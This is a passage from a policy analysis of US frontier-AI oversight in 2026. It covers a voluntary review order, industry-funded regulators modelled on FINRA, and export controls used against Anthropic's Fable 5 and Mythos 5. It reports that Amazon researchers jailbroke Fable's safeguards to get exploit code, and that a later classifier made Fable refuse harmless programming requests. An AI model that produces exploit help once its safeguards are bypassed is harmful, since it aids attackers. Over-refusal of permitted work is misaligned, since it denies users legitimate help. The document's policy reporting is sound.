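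Companies still decide when to release their models. They also get a ready-made procedure, whereas Anthropic had to invent its own for Glasswing. DeBlanc-Knowles counts this as one of the order's two clear benefits. Her colleague Kit Conklin considers the arrangement far better than licensing because the government can study new risks without slowing American companies down. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* makes the same argument for treating developers as partners. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, was among those who praised the order, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers*.

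But a company that can refuse may do so when it matters most. DeBlanc-Knowles can easily imagine a developer rushing a model to market instead of waiting for officials. Ferren still expects the leading labs to take part, if only to head off stricter rules. That incentive lasts only while stricter rules seem likely, and the president's dislike of regulation makes them seem less likely. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) accepted that voluntary cooperation can work but asked how long it would keep working. He called it untenable to leave national security to the "judgment and goodwill of a few companies".

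One reply is that the voluntary process creates the benchmarks, staff and working relationships that any stronger system would need. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that largely welcomed the order, praised it for laying such foundations (Rosen and O’Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*). Dean Ball objected to the order for much the same reason. Both sides expect the process to become more than voluntary but disagree about whether that would be good.

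### Choosing the trusted partners

Critics of review had already warned that officials could use early access to favour some firms. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners beyond the general aims of promoting "secure innovation" and protecting critical infrastructure. It also gives companies no way to appeal if officials and the developer leave them out.

The White House says the administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Outsiders could check that more easily if the criteria were public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Secrecy is a weak reason not to publish them, because officials could do so without naming the partners or revealing anything about the NSA's tests.

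Good criteria would also need to account for who can use a frontier model. Jam Kraprayoon of IAPS points out that hospitals often have tight budgets and small security teams, so they need tools that fit their work and people to help install them. Safa Shahwan Edwards of the Atlantic Council likewise found no matching investment in training. The order's search for grants does little about this because it targets applicants who develop detection tools, not hospitals that need staff to use them.

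One patch from the companies and volunteers who maintain widely used software can protect thousands of hospitals, although each hospital still has to install it. This is an argument for giving the maintainers early access first.

### Gaps in the review

The most serious gap concerns models that a company uses internally and never releases. Joe O'Brien of IAPS notes that developers use their most capable models internally first, often long before the public sees them, and may never release some. A developer could ask the NSA about such a model, since the order covers models "under development". But the 30-day access period is tied to a planned release to trusted partners, so without one it has no starting point. The July break-ins, some of which involved unreleased models, showed why this matters. O'Brien wants the NSA to include powerful internal models whatever the company plans to do with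 them.

The order also doesn't explain what should happen if reviewers find something alarming. Suppose officials discover in the third week that Heron can reliably shut down a common type of power-station controller. They can ask the developer to delay the release, but the developer can refuse. Theo Bearman of IAPS wants the framework to set clear expectations for how companies will act on such findings before they pass the model on. A binding duty to fix the problem first would come close to the preclearance that Section 3(c) disclaims. But a developer could agree to answer each serious finding in writing before release. The company would still make the decision, but it would be harder for it to ignore a warning.

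Bearman also thinks more time would allow better tests, since outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short periods that companies give them. Under the order, officials must test the model and use it to strengthen their own defences in the same 30 days. The CAISI agreements partly make up for the short period because they also allow testing after release. Participation is voluntary, so a longer review would achieve less than a short one if it led companies to refuse.

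More evaluators would help as well. IAPS wants qualified outside organisations to share the work, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation concedes that an extra assessor takes time, which is a bigger drawback when the review is limited to 30 days.

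Officials could have closed several of these gaps in the detailed framework that the order required them to write. They finalised it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

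## The case for an industry-funded regulator modelled on finance

By July 2026 AI companies were complaining about the government's improvised demands. Executive Order 14409 let developers decline a review, but the June directive had still led Anthropic to switch off two models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to its latest model, Sol, at the government's request. Both companies called these interventions excessive, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that officials privately admitted a hands-off policy could not last.

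A self-regulatory organization (SRO) would replace such demands with written rules. Supporters think an industry-funded body under federal supervision would have both the expertise and salaries of private industry and the force of law. They usually model it on FINRA, which regulates brokers.

### How FINRA works

Congress began to rely on self-regulation in finance with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) but left stock exchanges to police their own members. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers and dealers who traded outside the exchanges. They formed the National Association of Securities Dealers, which merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to become FINRA.

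Joining was voluntary at first. But the 1938 act let members deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a firm that stayed out lost money. Congress did not generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983, as Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy pointed out in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

FINRA has more than 3,200 member firms, and a brokerage cannot trade securities without belonging to it. Industry fees cover its budget of about $1.3 billion, according to Thomas (2026) in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 industry governors, who must have a current or recent one.

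When FINRA makes a minor rule change, it takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major revision first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA's staff inspect firms and investigate suspected violations. They can seek fines, repayments to customers, suspensions and permanent bans. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

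The SEC can also add to, delete from or cancel FINRA's rules, though it seldom edits them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has less power over the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, another SRO, which writes reliability standards for power companies. The commission can order the corporation to propose a standard on a particular problem and can reject the result, but it cannot write the standard itself.

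Suppose an AI supervisor wanted a rule on models that companies use internally and never release. The SEC's powers would let it add the rule itself, while the energy commission's would let it request a draft, reject a weak one and ask again, so a reluctant industry could delay the rule for years. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggested combining the two systems. The supervisor would ask the SRO for a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate.

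### How the idea reached the White House

Mark Thomas was a student at Harvard Law School when he published his first proposal on 29 April. His main argument is that competition discourages caution, because a developer that spends longer on safety tests releases its models later and may lose customers and investors to a less careful rival. Thomas cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in promises that bound only itself while competitors were "blazing ahead". If every developer had to follow the same rule, caution would no longer put one company at a disadvantage. Developers can't easily agree on such a rule privately because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors.

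He gives three further reasons. Developers know things about their training and testing that outsiders do not, an SRO can update its rules faster than Congress can, and lawsuits come too late when the harm is irreversible. In his example, a new model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk, so the SRO's rules require the developer to run more tests before release. If the results are bad, the developer must fix the problem or hold the model back. If it releases the model anyway, the SRO can suspend the model and fine the developer.

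On 25 June, Google took up the idea in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. At first, the FARO would mainly check procedures. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and professional auditors would check once a year whether the company had followed it. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would also confirm to the FARO that it had followed the framework. Auditors would examine the models themselves only once the FARO had adopted technical standards, so until then a company could pass every audit by following a lax framework.

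Google has also been ambiguous about how binding the system would be. The paper describes comparable bodies as writing and enforcing binding rules, but the company's summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), refers to "voluntary audits".

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, went further than the lab's parent company by proposing, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a standards body that would test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them could become a condition of selling a model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the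 industry if models became too dangerous, The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* reported. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running "before year-end".

The proposal drew praise from people who rarely agree. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, while Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who had helped to stop the May draft, thought it had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation. This was a notable concession from an opponent of licensing, because the final stage of Hassabis's proposal would make a model's release depend on passing tests.

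The administration was already working on something similar. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen it. Officials hoped the plan would satisfy banks worried about cyberattacks as well as AI companies that wanted predictable treatment. According to Claims Journal, they had sped up their work after the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model, Kimi K3, and AI-related shares fell. They had not decided which tests the regulator would use, how to pay for it or what the SEC would do.

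The plan then advanced as far as a draft executive order. In late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cited two people who had seen the draft, which called for an SRO for companies that build state-of-the-art models. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, described the proposed organisation as a public-private body that would supervise model releases. Both articles reported that progress had stalled. The White House has not released the text, and it is unclear how closely the draft followed Bessent's plan.

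No revival of the draft was publicly known by early December. The AI order Trump signed on 29 September instead promoted the term "Super Intelligence" and came with the voluntary September accord. At the event, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

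### The proposals side by side

| | Thomas (July version) | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | A new Commerce Department agency built from part of CAISI | Commerce, Treasury or Energy | The federal government | SEC |
| Board | Independent majority, with industry seats filled by election | Independent directors and industry representatives | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Unclear |
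| Funding | A levy on companies that supply computing power | Industry | Industry | Undecided |
| Foreign models | Must meet the rules, but their makers get no vote | Covered, with mutual recognition between countries | Covered once testing is a condition of US release | Unclear |
| Enforcement | Inspections and lighter penalties by the SRO, major penalties by the supervisor | Annual audits and a statement of compliance before release | Voluntary tests that could become mandatory | Unclear |

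Thomas changed his design between April and July. In April he wanted a new supervising agency outside existing departments, a board seat for every member company and fees from the AI labs. By July he preferred supervision by the Commerce Department, because a new independent agency would be the hardest to get through Congress. He also preferred elected board seats, which he thought would make it harder for one company to pass rules that suited only itself.

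The choice of supervisor affects what the SRO could do. The SEC has more experience with SROs than any other agency, but Thomas notes that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge cyber or biological threats. CAISI has the staff but has never been a regulator, and the Commerce Department, which houses it, tends to promote the industries it deals with. Thomas accepts this because he thinks any agency's approach will now follow the party in power. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court let the president remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so only the SRO's private board would be outside the president's control.

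Foreign models are hard to regulate under any of these plans, because anyone can download an open-weight model, whereas a foreign brokerage needs access to American markets. Thomas would ban cloud providers and other businesses from offering foreign models that had not passed the SRO's tests. For open-weight models, the supervisor would keep a register of those it had cleared, and a company using one would have to certify that it had not weakened the safeguards. He concedes that a determined individual could still get around the rules, but argues that business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. This argument is less reassuring for hacking than for other risks, because a small criminal group can do great damage and would ignore the certification requirement.

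### Where AI differs from broking

In May, Michael Selig, the chairman of the federal agency that regulates futures trading, argued for SROs on the grounds that modern financial markets are too complex and change too quickly for government agencies to oversee alone (Selig 2026, *Keynote Remarks At FINRA 2026 Annual Conference*). The same is largely true of frontier AI, but FINRA's methods depend on conditions that AI does not yet meet.

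FINRA's inspectors have fairly clear standards for checking whether a broker kept records, disclosed a fee or put a customer's money where it belonged. AI evaluators have no comparable standard for whether a model is safe. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that benchmarks become too easy as models improve, that test results often lack an estimate of uncertainty, and that a certificate can go out of date as soon as a developer changes the model. They would therefore certify a company's procedures and continuous monitoring, not a single version of a model. This supports Google's choice to begin with procedures, but it doesn't justify letting each company write the framework that auditors judge it against.

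The test results would also be more sensitive than FINRA's inspection findings, because testing a frontier model might reveal a national security secret, such as a new method of attack. A body with early access to every developer's models would be a prime target for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it publish unclassified ratings, give confidential findings to the developer and keep dangerous details classified. They want these categories in place before the first classified finding because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits.

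Much of FINRA's enforcement also happens after misconduct has occurred. FINRA can make a broker repay a customer, but no AI company could repay the victims of a large attack on the power grid, so an AI regulator would need to rely far more on checks before release. Those checks would still miss break-ins during developers' own tests, like the ones that companies disclosed in July, but Thomas would extend inspections to training and internal use.

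Thomas also expects an AI SRO to have far fewer members than FINRA, perhaps a dozen. Regulators could watch them more closely than they can watch thousands of brokers, among whom Bernie Madoff hid a huge fraud for years. But each member would have far more influence over its regulator than an ordinary broker has over FINRA.

### Capture by the largest companies

FINRA's critics say it already suffers from capture, meaning that it has come to serve the companies it oversees. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerages over investors. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than following the rules.

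FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, used public records to identify at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's clients have an interest in showing that FINRA is lax, and SLCG may have judged firms differently from FINRA. Even so, FINRA's failure to label any firm is hard to reconcile with strict enforcement.

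Scandals have also led to reforms. In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq market were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The SEC responded by requiring more public representation on the governing board. Thomas sees this history as an advantage because a new SRO could start with the corrected design.

But a public majority on the board offers limited protection. With 12 public and 10 industry governors all voting, a united industry side needs only two public governors to win. FINRA's board chairman, Scott Curtis, is also the chief operating officer of Raymond James Financial, a large brokerage group (FINRA, 2026). Thomas would give independent governors a similar majority of two or three seats. More worryingly, he would seat a new independent governor only if most industry governors also approved. That should produce governors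 whom companies respect, but it would also let companies block anyone they expected to be strict.

Thomas argues that companies would want strict enforcement against their rivals. This is plausible for a rule that burdens some developers more than others, but the argument is weak for a rule they all dislike, such as a long test period for internal models, because they would all benefit from lenient enforcement.

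Industry funding creates a similar problem. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work into three parts.

- Money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe".
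- AI companies would pay for shared testing tools.
- Independent institutions would run the tests. One possible pairing is RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group.

Companies would also commit to several years of funding and model access, so they could not withdraw either one after a bad result. This separation is a better safeguard than board seats alone. But the money for standards would probably have to come from taxpayers or charities, even though stable industry funding was one of the main reasons for proposing an SRO.

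Thomas's levy on suppliers of computing power is meant to reduce the influence of any one AI developer. It would achieve less than it seems to, because Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models, and other large cloud companies own stakes in AI developers.

Established companies might also use the rules to keep newcomers out. Thomas thinks this danger is smaller than in broking, since a frontier model already requires billions of dollars of computing and compliance would add little to that cost. This argument is convincing for a start-up training its own frontier model, but much less so for a small company that builds on an open-weight model and would have to pay for safety tests. It therefore matters a lot who decides which companies must join. Thomas proposes an initial compute threshold that only the supervisor could change. Hoefer agrees that members should not control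 who must join.

Some critics object to what an SRO would leave out. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define which effects of AI count as problems. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that the public would trust a body that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They would reserve seats for public-interest groups and allied governments. Covering jobs, privacy and inequality would make the body more representative, but it would also give a new regulator much more to do before it had learned to test for the dangers that prompted its creation.

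Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* that self-regulation can be part of AI oversight but never all of it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical reasons for the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan but wanted a precise timetable for making the system mandatory. He also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

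### Growing federal control

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has published the opposite criticism. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, expects an AI SRO to end up under tight government control, as self-regulation in finance did. In the early years, SEC chairman William O. Douglas described the government's power as a shotgun that it kept behind the door and hoped never to use. Failures by the exchanges and brokers' bodies then led Congress to strengthen the SEC in 1975. The changes subjected more private rules and penalties to federal approval or review and gave the SEC greater power to alter rules and enforce the law directly.

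Frazier accepts that some of this was justified. He worries that a single body that sets standards, inspects companies, judges disputes and blocks releases would attract the same pressure. Each new approval and appeal would make it slower, until it lost its main advantage over an ordinary agency.

He would instead have Congress create several smaller bodies. One for cyberattacks would answer to CISA, and one for biological risks would answer to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set the capability threshold for frontier models and the minimum tests. Private evaluators would do the technical work, but a federal agency would either make any decision to suspend a model or exclude a company, or review it before it took effect.

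This arrangement suits a model built for one purpose, but a general model like Mythos might need clearance from several bodies for each release, and they could reach different conclusions or wait for one another. The history also supports his pessimism less than he suggests. Half a century after Congress tightened federal supervision, FINRA still writes most of its own rules and can usually finish a major revision in months.

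### The constitutional objections

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) with binding powers could be challenged on two constitutional grounds. The first is the private nondelegation doctrine, which forbids Congress from giving coercive government power to a private body unless a public official stays in charge. The second concerns how the people who exercise that power are appointed.

In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington issued the main recent ruling on FINRA, which had tried to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through an expedited process. The court held that FINRA probably could not do this before the SEC had reviewed the merits of the case, because expulsion would shut the firm out of the industry. The decision was preliminary, concerned one procedure, and left FINRA's other powers in place. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a federal district court rejected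 Alpine's broader challenge, according to Hoefer.

Rulemaking raises the same issue. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a new horse-racing SRO because the Federal Trade Commission, its supervisor, could not change the SRO's rules. Congress gave the trade commission that power within weeks. This is a reason to model an AI supervisor's powers on the SEC's rather than the energy commission's. Thomas and Hoefer both want the supervisor to be able to rewrite the SRO's rules, as well as reject them.

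The Alpine ruling would cause more trouble for an AI regulator than for FINRA because decisions about AI releases are so urgent. Suppose the SRO finds that Heron, the hypothetical model from the earlier example, can shut down power stations, and orders the developer not to release it. If a court treated that order like Alpine's expulsion, it could not take effect until the supervising agency had reviewed it. If the review took three months, the developer could release Heron in the meantime. Frazier suggests that Congress set deadlines for review and decide in advance whether a company may release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal. Congress could also let the supervising agency itself issue a short emergency order, which would avoid the problem of private coercion.

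The Washington Legal Foundation, a legal group that favours free markets, rejects the model. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause. The clause requires officers who exercise significant federal power to be appointed through a process involving the president and Congress, such as Senate confirmation. FINRA's staff enforce federal securities law, but none were appointed that way. The foundation has also made this argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

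Hoefer replies that a private body may test models, investigate failures and recommend action as long as a public agency makes the final decisions. Courts have allowed FINRA to operate on roughly this basis, so Morgan's argument would require a considerable change in the law. But the argument exposes a tension in Thomas's plan. Thomas values the SRO's board because the president cannot remove its members, while Morgan objects to FINRA because people outside the system of presidential appointment hold public power. Giving the supervising agency more control would make the SRO more likely to survive a legal challenge, but also more exposed to the politics Thomas wants to protect it from.

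### Designating individual companies

Finance offers a second precedent, in which the government picks out individual companies for stricter supervision. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators that the Treasury secretary chairs. The council can put an insurer or other non-bank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. People often call such companies "systemically important". Each decision to put a company under this supervision requires a two-thirds vote that includes the secretary's.

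The council designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and MetLife in 2014. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down its designation on two grounds. Under its own guidance, the council was supposed to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it had assumed that MetLife was in distress and considered only the damage that would follow. It had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The government dropped its appeal in 2018, and by the end of that year the council had rescinded the other three designations.

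A similar system for AI would let officials concentrate on the few developers whose models could do the most damage, without asking those companies to write their own rules. It would also encourage companies to reduce the danger so that they could escape supervision. In finance, GE Capital sold most of its lending businesses, and the council released it from supervision in 2016.

The MetLife ruling shows how hard it can be to defend a case-by-case decision. Officials who designated an AI developer might describe in detail what its model could do to a power grid, but a judge could ask how likely that was and whether they had weighed the cost of supervision. Classified tests would make both questions harder to answer in open court. The ruling came from a single district court and relied partly on the council's guidance, so Congress could write a law that required less of officials. Thomas wants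 individual designation only as a supplement, for companies that structure themselves to avoid the membership rules. He also thinks committees like the council have been too cumbersome to supervise an SRO.

### What an order could start

A president could begin some of this without Congress. Thomas proposes using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would protect them from antitrust claims while they formed an early version of the SRO. They could build on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates work on risk and that in April included every major American developer except Musk's xAI. The new body could write testing guidelines and send them to CAISI for approval. Agencies could then buy AI only from companies that followed the approved guidelines.

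That would give companies a reason to join, especially those that want military contracts. But a developer could give up federal sales and ignore the body, and the companies most willing to do so might be those that most need supervision. Thomas thinks early members would gain influence over rules that would probably last. This incentive weakened once the self-regulatory draft stalled, because the rules may never bind anyone.

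An executive order could not make membership compulsory, give a private body's rules the force of law or impose Thomas's levy on computing power. It also could not place AI developers under the SEC's existing system, because the securities laws provide for SROs of exchanges, brokers and clearing houses. The Dodd-Frank power to designate companies covers only financial firms. Each of these changes would need an act of Congress, as would a permanent antitrust exemption for safety work.

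Hoefer takes encouragement from finance, where membership was voluntary for decades before it became compulsory. He would start the same way with AI, and would have any later mandatory system expire after five years unless Congress voted to renew it. But Congress had authorised even the voluntary brokers' association of 1938, put it under the SEC and let its members deny their discounts to non-members. A body that rested only on an executive order would have none of that support, and the next president could withdraw the government's recognition on the first day in office.

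## The case for using export controls

The Commerce Department can use export controls to restrict a dangerous AI model within days, and a company that disobeys risks criminal penalties. The controls rest on an existing statute, whereas a self-regulatory organization would need Congress to make its rules binding. In June 2026 the department restricted two Anthropic models three days after their release. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

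### How export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers "dual-use" items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. These include a control list, which gives each sensitive item a number and sets out which destinations require a licence. A company that wants to sell a machine tool to India, for example, looks up the tool and the country, and applies to BIS if that combination requires a licence. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications.

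BIS can also control an item because of who will use it and why. A product that isn't on the list may still need a licence if the exporter knows it is going to a missile programme or, in certain countries, to a military intelligence service.

BIS can act quickly by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item or customer. The letter takes effect at once. BIS sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia as recently as 2025 to restrict sales to China, according to HSF Kramer (2026). A former State Department lawyer explains in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* that these letters often precede public rules.

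An export can happen entirely inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to foreigners with permanent residence in the United States.

Export controls generally stop applying to software or technical information once someone has published it without restricting its further distribution. This exclusion protects academic papers and most open-source software, and it makes open-weight models hard to control.

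### Speed and legal force

An export-control letter binds a company on the day it arrives, whereas Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days just to design a review process, and creating a new regulator would take much longer. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most export decisions from the usual public-comment requirement and from ordinary court review, so a company has few ways to delay them.

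The letters also give officials a way to respond to a developer that refuses to cooperate. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the order's voluntary process, S&P Global (2026) reported. Officials can also adjust a control, for example by exempting a power company one week and a foreign bank the next, which would be hard with a general ban.

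Officials can act quickly with export controls because they skip the steps that would test their reasons. Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and that no such review was required. At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. A critic in Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export-control authority the "fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

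### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially dangerous hacking help. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. The US government helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

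Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

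Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or giving access to any foreign national, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions the letter cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought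 the models' reported hacking ability gave officials a factual basis for that fear, but found no precedent for using the provision against every foreigner.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. To avoid breaking the order, it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. But the shutdown stopped the Glasswing partners from using Mythos to strengthen theirs.

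Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had seen only a narrow jailbreak, which revealed minor flaws that were already known. It argued that recalling a model on these grounds would halt almost all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

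The company later reported that, in its own tests, much weaker models, including its Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked Commerce to lift the restrictions, arguing that such abilities were far from unique, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. If they are right, the directive denied foreign attackers little that they could not get elsewhere.

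The government's best reply is that the jailbreak might have led to a broader one. Fable without its safeguards is essentially Mythos, and Anthropic expects someone eventually to find a "universal" jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of abilities. Officials who had just learned of a narrow jailbreak could not know how soon that would happen. This would justify an urgent investigation and perhaps a short pause. It is a weaker reason for taking Mythos offline too, since its users were partners whom Anthropic already trusted with fewer safeguards.

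### How the dispute ended

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, a letter allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for its own foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day after an absence of almost three weeks.

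In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed. Commerce thus used a dispute over two models to obtain promises about later ones. Executive Order 14409 could not require such promises from anyone.

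Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but the classifier made Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic said that researchers at CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published an assessment that would let outsiders judge how dangerous the jailbreak was.

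### Whether using a model online is an export

A Fable customer sends a request and gets an answer over the internet. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, stay on servers Anthropic controls. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might try to control, and the legal argument differs for each.

| Object of the control | Whom it would affect | Main legal difficulty |
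|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Small, because the weights are the technology itself |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for hacking help | Commerce would need to show which controlled items the answers help to make or use |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long held that using software online is not an export |

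The June letter covered all use, including remote use. But BIS had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of software is not an export if the customer never receives the technology or source code, and companies still rely on them. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use, and the bill went to a Senate committee, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Members would have had little reason to pass it if they thought BIS already had that power.

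Commerce could reply that using a model may reveal the technology inside it. In "distillation", a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a rival. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Programmers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rule on deemed exports excludes finished programs. The essay argues that the emergency economic powers behind financial sanctions would be an even weaker basis.

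Using Section 4817 also raises a procedural problem. The section requires the government to identify emerging technologies through a process that involves several departments and a public comment period, and to consider what foreign countries have already developed. Given Kessler's testimony, it is hard to see how the letter could have met these requirements.

No court has settled these questions. Legion, a legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Future directives could also end without a ruling. A developer that wants its product back has more reason to negotiate than to spend months in court, and judges may see nothing left to decide once officials lift a control.

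Commerce could reduce some of these problems by writing a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests putting models above a stated technical level in a temporary category of the control list. Every developer would then know what concerned the government, and Commerce would find it harder to single out a company it disliked. Suspicion that it was doing so was strong in June because Anthropic was already in court with the administration over a separate Pentagon blacklisting. The rule would not settle whether online use is an export.

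### Pressure without a letter

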